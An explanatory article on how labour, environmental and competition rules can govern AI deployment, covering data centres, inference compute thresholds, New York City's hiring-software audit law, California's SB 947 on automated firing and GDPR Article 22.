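# Labour, environmental and competition rules as safeguards on AI deployment

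## What the deployment layer is and how a rule can reach it

The deployment layer of artificial intelligence (AI) is everything needed to run a trained AI model for users: the data centres, the cloud services that rent out computing over the internet, the channels through which other software reaches the model, the organisations that use it, and the people who keep it working. Labour, environmental and competition law already apply to parts of this layer, and much of that law is older than the technology. In the past few years, legislators, unions, residents and competition authorities in several countries have used these laws, or written similar rules, to influence how companies use AI. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much protection this can give.

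A developer trains a model by running a long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer or an action. It continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, so the computing adds up. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference computing, and predicts that inference's share will grow.

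The best-known legal thresholds for AI, however, apply to training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither attaches any duty to inference. In the paper's example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that tries many answers or reasons for longer when used, so the second model would fall below both thresholds.

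### Following a request and a score

Suppose somebody types a question into a travel company's chatbot. The company's program adds instructions, such as to be polite and mention the company's hotels, and sends the text to the model's developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's service. The developer checks the account, applies its filters and passes the text to a cluster of specialised chips that hold the model's weights. The chips work out the reply a fragment at a time, and it returns through the API, usually within seconds. Nichols (2025), writing for town planners in the periodical *Zoning Practice*, traces such a question further back, to the power plants and transmission lines that supply the data centre housing the chips.

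Different parties control different steps. The travel company decides what the chatbot is for and what its customers see. The developer chooses which model answers, sets the price and terms, and can close the account. If the chips belong to a cloud provider, that provider can refuse to rent them. The data centre's operator runs the cooling and any generators on the site, the utility supplies the electricity, and a local or state authority has usually had a say in whether the data centre was built. One company can fill several of these roles. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the most advanced AI research was happening at, or in partnership with, a few very large computing firms, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

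An employer's use of AI on a worker involves less machinery and more discretion. For example, a warehouse might buy software to rate the people who pick items off its shelves. Handheld scanners log every item, the vendor's model turns the log into a score, and a supervisor gets a list with the lowest scores at the top. Someone on the list then loses shifts. Software like this is an automated decision system, because its score makes or shapes a decision about a person. The vendor chose what the score measures. The employer chose to buy the software and decided which data to feed it, what the cutoff score is, and what happens to people who fall below it. The workers being scored have no say in these choices and may never learn that the score exists.

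A company that builds a model or tool is usually called a developer, and one that uses it on workers, customers or the public is called a deployer. The vendor is a developer, while the warehouse and the travel company are deployers. A deployer may understand very little about the model it uses, which makes it an awkward party to place a duty on.

Three kinds of rule apply at different points along these two chains. Labour rules, such as New York City's audit law for hiring software, bind employers. They therefore reach the warehouse, as well as the firms that employ people to label data or screen content for AI companies.

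Environmental and electricity rules apply to sites, and whoever builds or runs a site must comply with them. One example is the air permits for the gas turbines at a data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the EU, according to *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026), a new data centre faces an environmental assessment before construction and conditions on its connection to the grid. The assessment does not address the continuing impact of existing data centres.

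Competition rules bind firms with market power. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for instance, puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach their customers. These rules are less obviously connected to AI than rules on hiring tools or turbines, but *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) explains that control over computing, cloud services, chips and deployment channels determines who can build AI systems at all and which kinds of system are profitable.

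### The case for acting here

A model's weights are a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it for the price of a disk, and nobody can recall the copies. But serving the model to ten million people requires buildings, electrical transformers, paying customers and a grid connection that may take years to get, all of which are hard to hide and slow to move.

Advanced models run in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, so Heim and colleagues propose that the firms that own those centres keep records of their largest customers, verify who they are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Providers already have much of the information they would need. They could probably use billing records and basic technical measurements to tell training from inference and measure how much computing each used. They could not tell what data had gone into a model without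 seeing the customer's code.

The paper is good evidence that the deployment layer has few owners and that a government can find them. But it proposes that cloud firms help enforce rules written for AI, so it doesn't show whether an air permit or a rule on changing cloud providers makes a model safer.

The other argument is that the laws and inspectorates already exist. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the AI Now Institute, a US research and advocacy group, puts "vigorously enforcing existing laws" first in its programme. It puts what it calls bright-line rules second. These are prohibitions simple enough to administer without much argument, such as a ban on using surveillance data to set wages. The institute prefers them to audits and risk assessments, which in its view depend on a well-staffed regulator and have tended to strengthen the biggest companies.

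One of its examples comes from Kaiser Permanente, a large US hospital group, where nurses halted the rollout of a system that, by their union's account, underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. The nurses also forced the group to set up a committee to oversee the system. The attraction of this approach is that the nurses did not need to take the model apart, because they knew the patients.

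Older laws can apply to AI, but only to a limited extent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, a 2023 survey by Salvi del Pero and Verhagen for the OECD, reported that litigants in Italy had successfully used anti-discrimination law in cases about AI at work. It also found that existing legislation was often a poor fit for workplace AI and that there was little case law.

The claim about inspectors is weaker. According to the AI Now Institute, only two US enforcement agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were known in January 2025 to be able to detect and investigate breaches of the law committed with AI, and both agencies' teams then shrank considerably. An official who can check a timesheet may not be able to assess a scoring model. The institute also concedes that deployers may lack the information they need to comply with the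 law unless the law covers developers too. It therefore wants duties at every stage, from data collection to final use, not only at the deployment layer.

### Objections

An air permit limits what a data centre's turbines emit, and the limit is the same whether the data centre runs a homework helper or a model that can write malware. For anyone who worries mainly about dangerous capabilities, this is a nearly fatal defect. Training thresholds have gaps, but they at least try to identify the most capable models and put duties on the people who make them. Competition rules have the same weakness as air permits, because they can open a market to more AI companies without making any of their products safer.

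*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) addresses a milder version of the complaint. It lists harms at each stage of AI's supply chain, including, at deployment, the exploitation of gig workers, unfair surveillance and the emissions from running models. A critic could object that laptops and search engines cause many of the same harms, so the subject is not really AI. The paper accepts that other industries share these harms and argues that AI can therefore borrow the checks those industries already use. That is a fair answer for wages and emissions, but not for harms that come from what the model itself can do.

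The AI Now Institute wants to use rules on data centres to govern AI deployment as well. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* includes a category of measures meant to ensure that any data centres that are built do not serve technology that harms the public. A planning board would then have to judge software as well as noise and water, and some of that software would not exist yet when the board voted.

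Opponents also say that these rules slow down useful AI. Gerrard (2026), in *Data Centers Face Volatile Regulatory Landscape*, counts more than 700 data centres under construction across 40 US states, and writes that unstable state and local rules have raised the cost of capital and led to the cancellation of many projects. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* reports over 200 state bills on data centres in 2025, of which more than 40 became law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of development that year. This estimate combines blocked and delayed projects, so it is a poor guide to how much computing capacity was lost.

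The AI Now Institute considers cancellations like these a success. The industry's side objects that county boards can block projects of national interest. Scott Segal of the US law firm Bracewell says the country will end up building data centres whatever happens: "It's too important" (Bracewell, 2026). Some legislatures side with the industry, and West Virginia now forbids its counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centres "in any way".

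The argument about delay is more balanced in the workplace. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen note the concern that badly designed or inconsistent rules raise compliance costs and hold back useful AI. They add that clear rules can speed adoption by making employers less afraid of being sued.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. Anybody can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on a private machine. A regulator could ignore open-weight models if they were years behind closed ones.

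The leading open-weight models are months behind the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Developers may have reached these scores sooner with unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

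Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier seems somewhat longer for cyberattack skills, which matter more to the safety argument, than on a general index. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Even a half-year lag offers little reassurance. Epoch AI also reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

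Downloading a model is easier than running it. According to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), GLM 5.2, the previous version, needs a high-end workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards. Smaller models need far less. Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best of six to twelve months before. It cautioned that small models are often tuned to the tests and may do worse in real use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone with no signal.

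Private hosting weakens environmental and competition rules more than labour rules. A server in a back office is too small to concern an environmental regulator, and its owner may have no dealings with a cloud provider that competition rules could reach. But a warehouse that runs its scoring model on such a server is still an employer with the same duties to its pickers, although an inspector would find fewer records held by third parties. None of the three kinds of rule reaches a lone attacker with a downloaded model, who has no staff, no site that needs a permit and no market power. A business that wants to serve millions of people with the same free model needs a data centre, where the ordinary rules apply.

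### Five questions to put to a rule

The general arguments settle rather little, because so much depends on how a particular rule works. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. **Whom does the rule bind?** In the chatbot's case it could be the travel company, the developer, the cloud provider or the operator of the site. A duty on a party that lacks the relevant information, or the power to change anything, will do little.

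2. **What triggers the duty?** It may be an event, such as a dismissal, or a quantity, such as the megawatts of power a data centre can draw. It may also be an official decision that a company counts as a gatekeeper. Where the trigger is a number or a definition, somebody will try to stay just outside it.

3. **What must the bound party do?** A disclosure rule requires it to publish or report facts and sets no limit on the conduct it reports. A duty of human review requires a person to check an automated decision before or after it takes effect. Other rules cap something, or forbid it.

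4. **Who can check?** The picker cannot see how the model arrived at the score, and a neighbour cannot read a data centre's meter. According to the AI Now Institute, many US data centres fail to report even their power and water use. Without access to the facts, a right to complain is worth little.

5. **How easily can a firm avoid it?** The commonest worry is relocation, which means moving an activity to a place or a form that the rule does not cover. The AI Now Institute, although it campaigns for local limits on data centres, warns in *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* that restrictions in one locality can push the buildings onto the neighbours, and Heim and colleagues expected the same between countries. A change of form can be cheaper still. The warehouse could keep its software and its list, and start describing the score as advice to the supervisor.

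## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The law bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants notice. Hiring software can fall outside the law if its score is described as only advice.

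These duties fall on the deployer. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for employers, explains that a vendor has no duty to arrange an audit of its own tool. A vendor may still commission one and offer it to its customers.

### Decisions, notices and penalties

The law covers every stage of hiring and promotion. If software discards half of the CVs before anybody reads them, the employer needs an audit, even if a manager makes the final choice. The law doesn't cover pay, shifts or dismissals, so the warehouse that scores its pickers would need an audit only if it used the scores to decide promotions. Other laws, such as California's from 2026, cover firing by software.

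The law applies only to jobs based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to such an office. DCWP also excludes software that searches a bank of CVs or picks people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. An employer can therefore use a model to choose who hears about a job without having it audited.

Applicants who live in the city must get notice ten business days before the employer uses the tool. The employer can post one general notice on its careers page and, after ten business days, use the tool for any job it advertises. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to ask for a different selection process or an accommodation. DCWP's rule does not require employers to offer a different process to anybody who asks, so applicants have less than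 the right to "opt out" described in the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DLA Piper puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year could cost nearly $550,000 if it were detected.

### The impact ratio

Most of the required audit is simple arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and the software passes 300 of the women and 400 of the men to the next round. The selection rates are 30% and 40%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, and the result is the impact ratio. For women it is:

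0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

In other words, the software selects women three-quarters as often as men.

Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 set a benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.8, for this ratio. A lower ratio generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages one group, whether or not anybody intended it to. If the rate for men is 40%, the rate for women would have to be at least 32% to meet the benchmark. A rate of 30% would give a woman who sued useful evidence. But the benchmark is only a rule of thumb, and the employer could still defend the software as a fair test of who can do the job.

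Local Law 144 uses the federal guidelines' calculation but not their four-fifths benchmark. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) cites the section of the guidelines that contains the four-fifths figure, but it sets no passing score. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, and keep using the tool. The law is a disclosure rule, like the EU's reporting duty for data centres.

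The idea behind the law is sensible. City, state and federal laws already prohibit discrimination in hiring, but rejected applicants see only their own rejections, while a published ratio shows the pattern across applicants. DCWP sends discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, so the audit could supply evidence for a case that another body brings.

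DCWP's rule includes made-up results for two tools, one that screens CVs and one that scores applicants for "culture fit". When a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

| Example | Group | Group's rate | Highest rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation above | Women | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
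| CV screening | Women | 47% | 48% | 0.98 |
| CV screening | Native American women | 41.2% | 52.2% | 0.79 |
| Culture fit | Women | 44.7% | 54.3% | 0.82 |
| Culture fit | Asian women | 25% | 75% | 0.33 |

In both of DCWP's examples, the ratio for women as a whole is above 0.8. The ratios below 0.8 for particular groups of women are visible only because DCWP requires auditors to examine sex and race in combination as well as separately. This requirement is a strength of the rule, but the rule does not require figures on age or disability.

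A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The CV example has only 17 Native American women, and the tool selected seven of them. Selecting one more would raise their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. DCWP lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

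Comparing how many men and women score above the median can also miss differences among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if men hold the top 20 scores and the employer interviews only those candidates, no woman gets an interview.

The applicants in the audit may also come from other employers. An employer can rely on pooled data from several users of the same tool if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The other companies need not have been hiring for similar jobs. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where that data came from. Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex from other information, so anyone who leaves those boxes blank is excluded from the calculation and appears only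 in a count of unknowns.

The rule also has no trigger for an earlier audit if the vendor changes the model during the year.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses Local Law 144 as its case study, points out that the city left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, but it bars anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the vendor or the employer, from auditing it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, ran into problems with data requirements and reliability when they built software to carry out these audits.

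### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check whether each of 391 employers had posted an audit and a notice, and how easily a job seeker could find and use them. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Groves and colleagues had earlier found only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

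Some of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites may have been complying with the law. They may not use hiring software at all, or may use software that the law does not cover. Others may have decided that the law does not cover their software, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which is what Wright and colleagues mean by "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer whose audit showed a ratio of 0.6 would have a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool, because publishing the result would give evidence to everyone it had rejected. Wright and colleagues also suggest that employers' discretion may explain the good results. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the hiring software that New York employers use.

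### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and the discretion comes mainly from that wording. DCWP's rule defines the phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

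The law applies to an employer that combines a software score with an interview if the score counts for 60% of the decision and the interview for 40%. If each counts for 50%, the score no longer outweighs the interview, so the law does not apply unless the employer lets the score overrule the interview. Many recruiters use no percentages. They look at the score, read the CV and form an impression, and their employer can say in good faith that the score was one consideration among several.

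*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls the employer's discretion over whether a tool falls under the law "unfettered". An employer does not have to register its tools with the city or explain why it thinks a tool falls outside the law. In slides for a 2023 briefing, DCWP advised employers to consult experts on whether their tools qualified. An expert working for the employer will know that the employer saves money if the tool does not qualify.

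Other parts of the definition are also open to dispute. Software counts only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights, so a points system that a manager wrote by hand is exempt. Software that only translates or transcribes is also exempt. A chatbot that summarises applications is harder to classify. The rule lists scores, tags, rankings and recommendations, and a plain summary is none of these, but a recruiter who reads nothing else relies on it heavily.

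Some employers may really have given their software less weight to stay outside the law. That would arguably be a success, since people would be making more of the hiring decision. But without access to an employer's records and recruiters, an applicant, researcher or rival employer cannot tell whether it changed how it uses the software or only how it describes that use.

### The Comptroller's audit

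DCWP could have asked for that access. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, reported that the agency's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective".

DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits.

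The 17 are potential breaches of particular requirements, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. A bigger limitation is that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 as having published audits, so these employers had at least tried to comply. The comparison is good evidence that DCWP missed problems in public documents, but it cannot be used to estimate how many employers should have published an audit and did not.

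DCWP's staff had an enforcement workbook for these reviews but did not use it. When deciding whether there had been violations, they also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, with which they had an arrangement for technical help.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

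A working hotline might not have helped find many more violations. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and any notice they received, but applicants are unlikely to know that an employer used a tool if it posted nothing about it.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, train staff, track each complaint until it is closed, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways to find violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

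The agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and rarely gets one would see no such evidence even if most employers were breaking the law.

### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since taken over as DCWP commissioner under the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the agency now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The firm tells companies to list their automated hiring tools and prepare a response plan before DCWP contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)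 reports that Levine's approach to AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

All this makes it easier to reverse the refusal to look for violations. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and an analytics team could compare job advertisements, vendors' customer lists and employers' websites. It is less clear whether hiring software will get that attention. Most of the recent initiatives that WilmerHale lists concern consumer issues, including personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

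The employer's duties had not changed by August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt summarised them. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to the rule and still carries a note that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. In December 2025 the City Council passed a related measure, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which became Local Law 25 of 2026. It orders research on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees, but sets no deadline for finishing the study and does not change private employers' duties.

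Two states have since chosen different designs. Since 1 January 2026, an employer in Illinois violates civil rights law if its use of AI in covered employment decisions has a discriminatory effect. It must also tell employees about the AI, although by June the state had postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but drops the compulsory bias audit. Employers must give applicants and employees written notice of the tool's name, its purpose and the personal data it analyses. They still have some reason to test for bias, because courts may consider that testing when they weigh a discrimination claim.

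Connecticut's disclosure duties apply when the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision. This looks broader than DCWP's test, since a factor can be substantial without outweighing all the others. But the employer will still be the first to judge whether its software meets the test, and an applicant who gets no notice will have little reason to question that judgment.

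## Human review of automated firing in California and the EU

The requirements in California's new law on firing by software, Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), also depend on how much weight an employer gives to a score. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The EU has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, and a newer directive adds protections for people who find work through apps such as Uber. All these rules depend on human reviewers noticing when a machine's decision is wrong.

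### The veto and the second bill

Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, on 13 October 2025, after the legislature passed it in September. In his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that the bill would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to its ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a system, because ratings can help an employer reward good work. He wanted to see how well forthcoming regulations from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a new law.

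Those regulations give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, so nobody could have judged their effect when he signed SB 947. The other two objections did shape the new bill. The table compares the final text of SB 7, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), with the signed law, from GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
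| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days before a new system starts, plus notices to new workers and job applicants | None |
| List of systems in use | Required | Not required |
| Customer ratings | Never the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output, and compile and review any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision from the system's own data or other information |
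| Output that the reviewer cannot corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Partly on the employer |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 is narrower in most respects, but it has stricter rules for cases where the reviewer disagrees with the automated system's output, and it requires the employer to prove more.

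The most important loss in the drafting of SB 947 was its coverage of independent contractors. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" late in the process and removed "deactivation", the term for closing a worker's account on an app. Most app-based drivers in California are contractors, so the bill does not protect them, even though software already does much of what a supervisor would do for many of these drivers.

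### "Solely", "primarily" and neither

The law's broad definition of an automated decision system includes software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a simplified result, such as a score, that helps or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The software that scores the warehouse's pickers would qualify, but spam filters, calculators and databases do not. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing for employers, notes that the law applies to public and private employers of any size.

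An employer who relies solely on an automated system to fire someone breaks the law. If the employer relies primarily on the system, they must have a person corroborate the decision, tell the employee about the system's role and, on request, describe the employee's own data that was used. These three duties don't apply to an employer who gives the system less weight.

The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". When SB 7 used the same two words, the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips warned in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that there was no clear guidance on where "primarily" becomes "solely". The lower limit of "primarily" matters more, because an employer who falls just below it has none of the duties. New York City's audit law for hiring software has the same weakness.

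Legislators also weakened the review itself. An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The signed law lets the reviewer use the data behind the system's output "or" other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and interviews. CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager will need to review these other records, which is prudent advice, but the law does not require it.

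If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. Otherwise, the employer must give the employee a separate written notice when informing them of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name someone to contact.

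SB 947 also bans some uses even with human review. Employers may not use a system to infer an employee's race, religion or other protected status, to break employment law, or to predict who will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), the bill originally would also have banned systems for predicting employees' future behaviour, which could have included forecasts of who is likely to quit.

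### Enforcement

Employees cannot sue under SB 947, though earlier drafts would have let workers do so. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the bill (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). SB 947 provides only that the commissioner "may" enforce it, whereas SB 7 used "shall".

The $500 penalty is small. If each dismissal counted as one violation, a warehouse that wrongly dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000, which a large company could treat as a cost of doing business. Court orders, punitive damages and legal fees are a bigger threat, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the possible remedies.

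The law's most useful enforcement tool is the burden of proof it places on employers. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Investigators therefore don't have to work out what a manager was thinking. New York City's law has no equivalent provision.

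But someone must first discover that the employer used a system, and SB 947 does not require employers to give employees advance notice. The clause also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators removed deactivation elsewhere, and it omits termination. A court might well treat a dismissal for poor performance as disciplinary, but employers could argue that the clause does not cover it.

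### One low score and three managers

Suppose that in August 2027 a California warehouse dismisses a picker because her score is 41 and the cutoff is 50.

A warehouse breaks the law if a manager sees a worker's software-generated score and signs her dismissal without looking at anything else. Even if the warehouse argues that the signature shows it did not rely solely on the software, it still broke the law by relying primarily on the software without anyone corroborating the result.

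Suppose the manager reads a one-page summary of the worker's picks per hour and idle minutes over the past month, and agrees with the score. The warehouse has relied primarily on the system, so it must send the notice and describe her data if she asks. It is less clear whether the manager has corroborated the decision. Figures taken from the scanner logs probably count, because the law allows the reviewer to use the data behind the score. But if the scoring software wrote the summary, the manager may have only checked the system's output against more of its output, because the law defines output as any information the system generates.

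A reviewer with the original logs could catch an arithmetic error, but even those logs wouldn't show whether a picker spent 40 idle minutes chatting or waiting for someone to fix a conveyor belt.

A more careful manager asks the picker what happened and reads her whole file, including her supervisor's evaluations. If she spent most of the month beside a broken conveyor, the score is misleading and the warehouse may not use it to dismiss her. If the file instead contains several warnings for unsafe conduct, and the manager dismisses her mainly for those, the warehouse has not relied primarily on the score, so SB 947 does not require it to give her notice or a description of her data. The warehouse must provide both if the score was still the main reason for the dismissal.

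The last two situations could produce identical paperwork. If the picker challenged her dismissal through the Labor Commissioner, the warehouse would have to prove which situation had occurred, but only after someone had shown that the score played a part in the decision.

Whichever manager she gets, another California law bars employers from punishing anyone for missing a quota that leaves no time to use the bathroom, as a California Senate analysis of SB 947 notes. SB 947 covers only discipline and termination, so the warehouse might also avoid it by cutting her shifts instead of dismissing her and describing the cut as scheduling.

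### The three laws signed with it

Newsom signed three other workplace bills on the same day. None sets its own start date, and California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains.

SB 951 requires larger employers to add information to the notices they already send 60 days before a mass layoff, closure or relocation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must say so and give the number and type of jobs, the tasks it will automate and the kind of technology. The state will publish summaries every quarter.

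This disclosure rule could be useful, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) found that policymakers lack reliable data on when and where automation eliminates jobs. But the employer decides whether AI was a substantial cause, and may blame AI to look modern or keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. The existing notice law also covers only layoffs of at least 50 workers within 30 days at sites with at least 75 workers. A company that stops hiring but lays no one off sends no notice, although SB 951 orders a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

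AB 1883 forbids employers from using AI surveillance to infer an employee's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) still permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety". An employer might use that wording to justify a camera that looks for signs of anger. The EU has banned AI that infers emotions at work since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

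AB 1331 is the simplest of the four. Employers may not monitor employees in workplace bathrooms, with or without AI, and employees may usually leave tracking devices outside. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), employers may still record when somebody enters and leaves, so the warehouse can count how long the picker is away. AB 1883 and AB 1331 both carry penalties of up to $500 per violation. They are easier to apply than SB 947 because an inspector does not have to decide how much weight a manager gave to a score.

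### Article 22 and the drivers' cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the loss of a job. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

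Unlike SB 947, Article 22 covers contractors as well as employees, and it applies to any kind of significant decision. But it does not apply if a person makes a real contribution to the decision, even if an automated score was the main reason for it.

Employers could try to get around the rule by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

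The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea on 4 April 2023 in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It argued that the decisions were not fully automated because staff had reviewed the cases. But the court found that the human involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", because Uber had not shown that its staff really influenced the outcome.

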